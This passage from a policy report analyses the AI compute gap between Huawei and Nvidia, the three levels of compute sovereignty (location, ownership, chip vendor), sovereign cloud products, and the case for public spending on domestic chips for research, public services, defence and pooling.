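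The next year should provide a better test of how much computing power matters. The American rule of November 2026 restricts large-scale rentals, and *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on cloud partners abroad. ServerNews relays a forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, but it predates the rule and now looks too high. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, computing power was probably more important than their recent success suggested, and less important if they keep pace on Chinese chips. The effect of the chip restrictions will be hard to isolate, because American companies are also trying to stop Chinese laboratories from copying their models' outputs.

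Chinese chips can't easily fill the gap. Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). In its full analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. High-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

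Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is slower in 8-bit arithmetic than its predecessor, the 910C. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, while the 950 depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Huawei probably made the new processors smaller to get more working ones from each wafer. It compensates by linking hundreds of chips into one fast system, but this uses more chips and electricity.

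Some estimates overstate the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase from 2026 levels would give Huawei almost four times Nvidia's current output. The Council must have started from a far lower estimate of Huawei's production.

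The software for Chinese chips is weaker, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Some have trained models without them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If those chips were as fast as the 910C, they would equal about 38,000 H100s, close to the number needed for a frontier-scale run. Meituan's run may have been much smaller, because a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute.

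A country needs chips to run a frontier model as well as to train it. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference in 2025, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for about a billion users. At that rate, the 23 million people who use ChatGPT in South Korea each month would need about 20,000. Serving them a Korean model of similar size would take up between a quarter and half of the chips in the new programme. China has the same problem on a larger scale, since ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 345 million monthly users, and the chips used to serve them are unavailable for training.

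### Power, data, staff and capital

China's clearest advantage is in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that building power plants quickly could help China narrow the gap. More power partly compensates for inefficient chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice OpenAI's average in 2025, and a country with cheap electricity can afford that. But more power can't make up for a shortage of chips, and China already has more data-centre capacity than its accelerators can fill. A tenth of that capacity, filled with chips like OpenAI's, would hold over two million H100-equivalents, twice what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

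In the US, electricity may be a tighter limit than chips. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need nine gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors, and consider power the most likely constraint on further growth. Countries with spare electricity, such as the Gulf states, can use it to attract American data centres.

Data seems to be a smaller obstacle, at least for a country that can collect text from the whole web. South Korea has set aside 17% of its frontier budget for data, and SK Telecom had twice as many tokens for A.X K2 as it had the computing power to use.

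Skilled staff matter a great deal, even to companies with many chips. Meta had about a million H100-equivalents for its frontier laboratory and still offered top researchers enormous pay packages to improve its models. SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year (a price that also includes part of Colossus 2). Anthropic had a stronger model and more customers, so it could make better use of the chips than SpaceX could. A government that buys a large cluster before it has a capable team could also end up renting it out.

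Many governments could afford a single run of threshold size if they found a cloud company with enough free chips. Such a run takes about 88 million H100-hours, which would cost $130–260 million at the $1.50–3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. The true cost may be higher, because rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026.

Staying at the frontier costs far more than reaching it once. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The entire budget of South Korea's frontier programme would cover about one month of Anthropic's spending at that rate. South Korea's government and the EU could probably each pay for one model that briefly counts as frontier scale, but neither has announced enough public money to train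 a model several times larger the following year. Private investors will want to see customers before they provide the rest.

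## Compute sovereignty and the argument for buying domestic chips

Most governments can't afford to keep training models at frontier scale, but many still want accelerators at home so that no foreign company or government can cut off their access. This aim is usually called compute sovereignty, meaning a state's control over the computing capacity it relies on. The "domestic chips" that governments buy are nearly always American chips installed within the country.

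Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, break the idea down into three levels, each with its own question:

1. How much AI computing power is on the country's territory?
2. What is the nationality of the companies that own the data centres?
3. What is the nationality of the companies that supply the accelerators?

A government with a data centre on its territory can inspect it, enforce its own laws there and, in an emergency, take it over. Domestic ownership adds some protection against a foreign government's orders. Richardson and colleagues point out that US and Chinese laws can compel those countries' companies to hand over data wherever they store it. A domestic chip vendor makes it harder for a foreign government to stop the supply of new chips.

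Hawkins and her colleagues leave governments to decide which kind of control they need, because each has drawbacks. Attracting foreign data centres, for example, makes the supply of computing power more secure, but the centres use electricity, water and land.

### What a census of cloud companies found

The three researchers looked for each kind of control in the public cloud, where anyone can rent computing power on demand. They chose nine companies that together hold about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the US, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. For every "cloud region", a cluster of large, linked data centres, they recorded which accelerators a customer could rent, using the companies' public websites and customer pages. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* recommends this method as cheap and transparent.

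ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had accelerators: 26 in the US, 22 in China, 27 in the EU and 57 elsewhere. These 132 were in only 33 countries. Twenty-four had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had only chips for inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with any accelerators, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

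Ownership was much more concentrated. American companies operated 87 of these AI hubs, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only 26 hubs were in the US, so at least 61 of the 87 were abroad. Only the US, China and a handful of European countries had cloud accelerators owned by a domestic company.

That last result depends partly on which companies the census covers. The researchers added three fairly small European providers but none from South Korea, Japan or India. South Korea therefore fails the ownership test, even though its cloud companies have installed thousands of GPUs under a government programme. The researchers acknowledge that local providers outside the census may contribute a meaningful amount of compute.

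The census also records which types of chip a customer can rent, but not how many. The US and China look almost equal by number of regions, although American companies own far more of the world's AI computing power. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins asked ten experts about chip quantities for an earlier census, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. None could or would give figures, because cloud companies keep them secret. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type, so better data would probably show a wider gap.

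Public supercomputers and companies' private clusters are missing too. In the earlier census, from October 2023, Finland had one cloud region and no GPUs for rent, so the researchers classed it as a "compute desert", even though it hosted the public supercomputer LUMI. The omission matters here because many governments buy a public supercomputer when they want sovereignty.

The OECD now runs an automated version that queries the cloud companies' systems directly and covers smaller areas than a cloud region. It sorts chips into four tiers by what they can do, and gives each area the tier of its best chip. An area that offers only Nvidia's older A40 therefore gets the same top rating as one with thousands of B300s. A start-up can use these data to find out where to rent a suitable chip, but they don't show a ministry whether its country has enough chips.

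### Testing the three levels on real cases

All three machines in this table are on the territory of the country that uses them. The first two entries come from CNAS.

| Machine | Owner | Operator | Chip vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi's government cloud | Emirati government department, using G42's infrastructure | Oracle (US) | Nvidia (US) |
| Adastra2, France | GENCI, a French public body | CINES, a French public computing centre | AMD (US) |
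| Horinger, China | Huawei | Huawei | Huawei |

Abu Dhabi's cloud keeps sensitive government data in the emirate, which was one of its main purposes, but Oracle runs it. If the US government ordered Oracle to stop, the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, but Emirati engineers would have to get them working again without the company that set them up. The census would not have found this cloud because Oracle isn't one of the nine providers it covered.

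G42's 2024 partnership with Microsoft separates ownership from control even more clearly. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the UAE owns the physical infrastructure through G42, while Microsoft operates the cloud and has compliance duties under an agreement between the UAE and US governments. If computing power is counted by owner, this infrastructure is Emirati, even though an American company makes many of the decisions about security and permitted use. Anyone applying the three levels should therefore check who operates the infrastructure as well as who owns it.

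The UAE gained access and influence but rather little independence. It may still have made a good bargain, because it got advanced chips much sooner than it could have designed its own, and American operators probably made it easier to get American approval.

Adastra2 is a small addition to the French national supercomputer Adastra, with 112 AMD accelerators in servers from the American company HPE. The French presidency presents Adastra as one of three machines that strengthen the country's strategic autonomy. That is fair for everyday use, because French institutions own and run the machine and decide who gets time on it, and no American cloud company can suspend the service. But France would still need an American vendor's help to repair or replace the chips. Buying from AMD protects France if Nvidia raises its prices or runs out of stock, but not if the US restricts exports, because the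 US government regulates both companies.

A country could instead rent from both American and Chinese operators, so that neither government can cut off all its computing capacity. Richardson and colleagues found data-centre operators from both countries in only five places: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Investment was evenly split in Namibia, and the American operators typically had the larger share in the other four. Losing the American operators would therefore remove most of the capacity in a country like Saudi Arabia.

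Moving work between a US supplier and a Chinese one is also slow. US rules make it hard for Chinese companies abroad to buy new Nvidia chips, so their customers may have to adapt their software to Huawei chips. Storing the same data with both suppliers exposes it to two foreign legal systems. The second supplier is a backup only for work that the government has already tested there.

Horinger passes on all three levels, but Huawei has relied on foreign factories and memory, just as Nvidia relies on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Having its own chip vendor makes a country safer from a foreign sales ban, but not necessarily from losing access to a foreign factory.

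### How deep the dependence on US vendors goes

CNAS found that Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects in its Sovereign AI Index, or about 49 of roughly 109. The true share is probably higher, because some entries don't specify the accelerators. In Richardson and colleagues' data on projects outside the US, every AI project with GPU information used American designs. Both figures count projects, not chips, so a machine with 112 accelerators counts the same as a cloud with 4,000.

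Over three-fifths of the projects in the index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. Governments may be relying more on domestic companies, or the newer projects may not have announced their suppliers yet.

American law reaches further than American territory. Richardson and colleagues start from an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the US. They add the 48% of foreign data-centre investment that American companies operate:

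0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

By one estimate, the US government could claim some legal authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. The estimate uses investment as a proxy for capacity, and it may be too high because Chinese projects are poorly documented. A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, because the host country can make a competing claim. The outcome then depends on what the company does and which government can enforce its orders.

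CNAS concludes that a country which builds its own data centre to escape American clouds "only shifts exposure" to another American product. This is true, but the shift can matter a lot. A cloud company can suspend an account in a day, whereas chips already in the country would keep working if Nvidia stopped selling there. Even if one in twenty failed each year and nobody could repair them, a cluster of 5,000 would still have about 3,900 after five years. The country would have time to find another supplier, though its machines would fall further behind the newest ones.

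The protection begins only when the chips arrive. American export controls on Nvidia chips considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

### Sovereignty as a product

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued since 2023 that every country needs to build its own sovereign AI. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported an "AI factory", its name for a ready-made AI data centre. They put Nvidia's revenue from sovereign AI at about $30 billion. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships, some involving data centres that will run its models locally.

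*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) examines how an abstract political wish turns into specific projects such as sovereign clouds, local data storage and multilingual models. The cloud products are the easiest to compare. Meinhardt and colleagues distinguish three types:

| Who runs the cloud | Example | Main protection | What the customer still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US cloud company | Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | Customers can hold the encryption keys, so Microsoft can't read their data | Microsoft's continued service, under US law |
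| A local company | S3NS in France, using Google's technology | Harder for US authorities to demand data | Google's software |
| Approved local staff, with no link to the global cloud | Google Distributed Cloud | Keeps working if the connection to the company is lost | Foreign chips, repairs and software updates |

These products have improved. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the versions on sale since 2020 mostly promised to store data in the customer's region and limit the company's access to it. Some also promised that staff based in the region, though not necessarily citizens, would process the data. Amazon's new European cloud is separate from its global network, and only EU residents operate it. But Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries, so it gives weaker legal protection than a cloud that a European company controls.

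Critics call such offers "sovereignty washing", because they increase a country's reliance on the companies it wanted to escape. A government that builds everything on Nvidia's hardware and software would have to rewrite much of its code to switch to AMD. One that relies on OpenAI's closed models can't inspect or change them. OpenAI also decided on its own to shelve its Stargate project in the UK, which left British plans incomplete.

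The products meet real needs. They gave some local developers their first access to GPUs, and a large cloud company may be able to negotiate with Nvidia better than a small ministry can. Meinhardt and colleagues are quite critical of Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Their criticism is more credible because all four companies give money to the Stanford institute where they work, and one of the researchers is a consultant to Google.

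A ministry considering an offer could ask the vendor to disconnect a trial system for a week to see which functions stop working. The country would not control those functions in a crisis.

### Is public spending on domestic chips justified?

The case for public spending on chips assumes that the market leaves some need unmet, that chips in the country would meet it, that the government can afford enough of them, and that the same money would bring less benefit elsewhere. The strength of these assumptions depends on what the chips are for.

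#### Research

Many academic researchers clearly need more GPUs, because they can use only a few at a time. For steady use, buying machines and sharing them is usually cheaper than renting. Government grants to rent GPUs would also help, and a sceptic could argue for them on the grounds that researchers are short of money, not chips.

The state also has a good reason to pay. Economists call published research a public good because one person can use a result without leaving less for others, and its authors can't easily charge for it. Companies therefore fund too little of it. The chips are not public goods, because two people can't use the same GPU-hour, so the argument is strongest when users have to publish their results, as companies do on EuroHPC's machines. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research body that published Davies and Vipra's *Computing Commons*, favours public computing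 power that serves the public interest rather than merely subsidising the dominant companies.

Research is a good argument for public chips but a weak one for keeping them in the researcher's own country, since a physicist in Lisbon can use a EuroHPC machine in Germany. Location matters mainly for data that can't legally leave the country, such as some patient records.

The sums available are large enough to make a difference, but they could also be spent well elsewhere. The £225 million that the UK announced for Isambard-AI would have paid 450 researchers for five years, at an assumed cost of £100,000 a year each. Nobody has shown whether the machine or the researchers would produce more. Computing power is only weakly linked to citations, which is a reason not to spend everything on chips, and the Swiss experience with Apertus suggests that a large machine without skilled engineers would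 be a poor investment.

#### Public services

A tax office or hospital mainly needs to run a model safely, which takes far fewer chips than training one. Private cloud companies already sell this service. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* argues that countries don't need a sovereign cloud to have sovereign AI, and that many now demand much more than strong security and local data centres. The argument seems right for a chatbot that explains recycling rules, but it is less convincing for asylum files or tax records, where a foreign court order or a suspended account could do serious harm.

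Domestic chips meet that need if a domestic organisation also runs them. They don't have to be the newest, and the cost is modest. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to users, a government with 100,000 office staff would need 87 H100-equivalents. If its staff used the system ten times as heavily, it would need 870, which would cost about £36 million at Isambard-AI's price per chip. The chips could run a domestic or foreign open-weight model.

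A government could instead spend the money on adopting AI faster. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. A ministry that waits three years for its own data centre may lose more than it would have risked by renting. It can avoid much of this conflict by keeping only its most sensitive work on its own machines. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act similarly sets four tiers, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location for more sensitive infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*.

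#### Defence

Armed forces need systems that keep working during a conflict, including a dispute with the country that supplied them. Companies already meet part of this need by selling disconnected clouds, and Amazon provides infrastructure for British intelligence agencies. But Meinhardt and colleagues report questions about how disconnected some of these systems are, and about whether European defence agencies' heavy reliance on American cloud companies could still leave them vulnerable to a shutdown.

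A defence ministry could remove most of the risk of a sudden shutdown by running its model on chips in a military data centre, with local staff and the model's parameters stored on site. It might still be unable to get new chips in a long conflict. Stockpiling spare accelerators could reduce that risk, though they would lose value every year in storage.

Few finance ministries would find the cost prohibitive, but the benefit is hard to compare with that of, say, more air defence. One way is to treat the chips as insurance:

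yearly chance of losing access × damage prevented > yearly cost

Suppose a secure cluster costs €50 million a year and would prevent €1 billion of damage if foreign services stopped. It is worth buying if the chance of losing access is above 5% a year. Nobody knows the probability, but officials who want the money should at least state the probability they assume. The case is stronger for a country that already uses AI for essential military tasks, because losing access would do more damage there.

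#### Bargaining power

Some governments want chips so that they can negotiate with Washington, Beijing or a large AI company from a stronger position. No company can fully provide that, because the seller would be one of the parties they want to negotiate with. Lehdonvirta compares countries that produce computing power with oil producers, whose control of a critical resource gave them unusual political influence. But a country that buys Nvidia chips is more like an oil importer with a large storage tank, which can withstand an interruption for a while but still depends on imports.

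The best reply is that even limited reserves improve a government's negotiating position. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a government's rules for AI companies lack credibility if it has no computing power of its own to fall back on, because a company can ignore them when they matter most. The institute proposes a deliberately small amount of shared capacity, enough to make dependence on foreign suppliers reversible. This seems plausible for essential services, but less so for access to the best models, which a small reserve could not replace.

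The weakest premise of this argument is that a country can afford it. A country can't credibly threaten to do without American AI unless its companies, as well as its ministries, have a good alternative, and few countries could pay for one alone. The money might also buy more influence elsewhere in the supply chain. ASML in the Netherlands makes lithography machines that every maker of advanced chips needs, and South Korea's memory companies supply a component that Nvidia can't get enough of. A country with a realistic chance of building such a company would probably gain more from it than from 5,000 imported accelerators, though building one could take decades.

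### Managed interdependence and pooling

Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and a Brussels think tank, CEPS, conclude that almost no country can control everything AI requires, from minerals and energy to chips, data and models. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government decides which foreign suppliers it can accept and reduces the risk from the rest. For each part of the supply chain, it should ask:

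- Would losing this part stop everything else?
- Can the government improve its position within about three to five years?
- Are there real alternatives to the main supplier?
- If not, can it reduce the risk through contracts, a second supplier or technical design?

Accelerators are essential, most countries can't develop competitive ones within five years, and the alternatives to Nvidia are mostly American. A government can still depend less on any one supplier by writing software that runs on both Nvidia and AMD chips, requiring cloud companies to make it easy to move data out, and spreading its contracts. Tanner and colleagues expect most countries to get more control from building applications than from trying to make chips.

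They also warn that national systems can become stranded investments that nobody uses. Richardson and colleagues offer some support for this, since 12% of the projects they examined had reported delays, cancellations, trouble finding customers or other serious setbacks. The true rate may be higher, because many of the projects were still at the planning stage and organisers rarely publicise their failures.

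Managed interdependence suits the companies that sell the chips and cloud services. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC donate to Brookings, though it states that donations do not influence its findings. CNAS reached a similar conclusion from its index, and the facts about the supply chain are hard to dispute. A more serious objection is that contracts and second suppliers help most in commercial disputes. If the US government restricted all its companies at once, a customer of both Nvidia and AMD would lose both suppliers.

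Countries can also pool their money. Supporters of EuroStack, a proposal for European digital infrastructure, want about €300 billion over ten years for shared capacity. That averages about €30 billion a year for the whole plan, well below what OpenAI alone planned to spend on computing in 2026. Even a pool this large would not guarantee Europe a place among the leading developers, but it would buy far more than any one member's budget.

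Ten countries with 5,000 H100s each could all serve their own researchers, but none could train a model at frontier scale. If they put all 50,000 chips in one place, they would have enough for a 90-day run at frontier scale by the standard of late 2026, but they would have to agree on one model and stop most other work on the chips for three months. EuroHPC shows that countries can share the cost of large machines and divide up the time on them, although its members use them for many separate projects, which is easier than agreeing on one model.

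Pooling also means that nine of the ten countries would have no chips on their own territory. The host could take over the machine in an emergency, when the others needed it most. The members could build two sites in different countries and agree in advance how to share them in a crisis, but splitting the chips would make it harder to train one large model. A single site is reasonable if the pool is for research. For defence or essential public services, each member would probably want a small cluster of its own as well.
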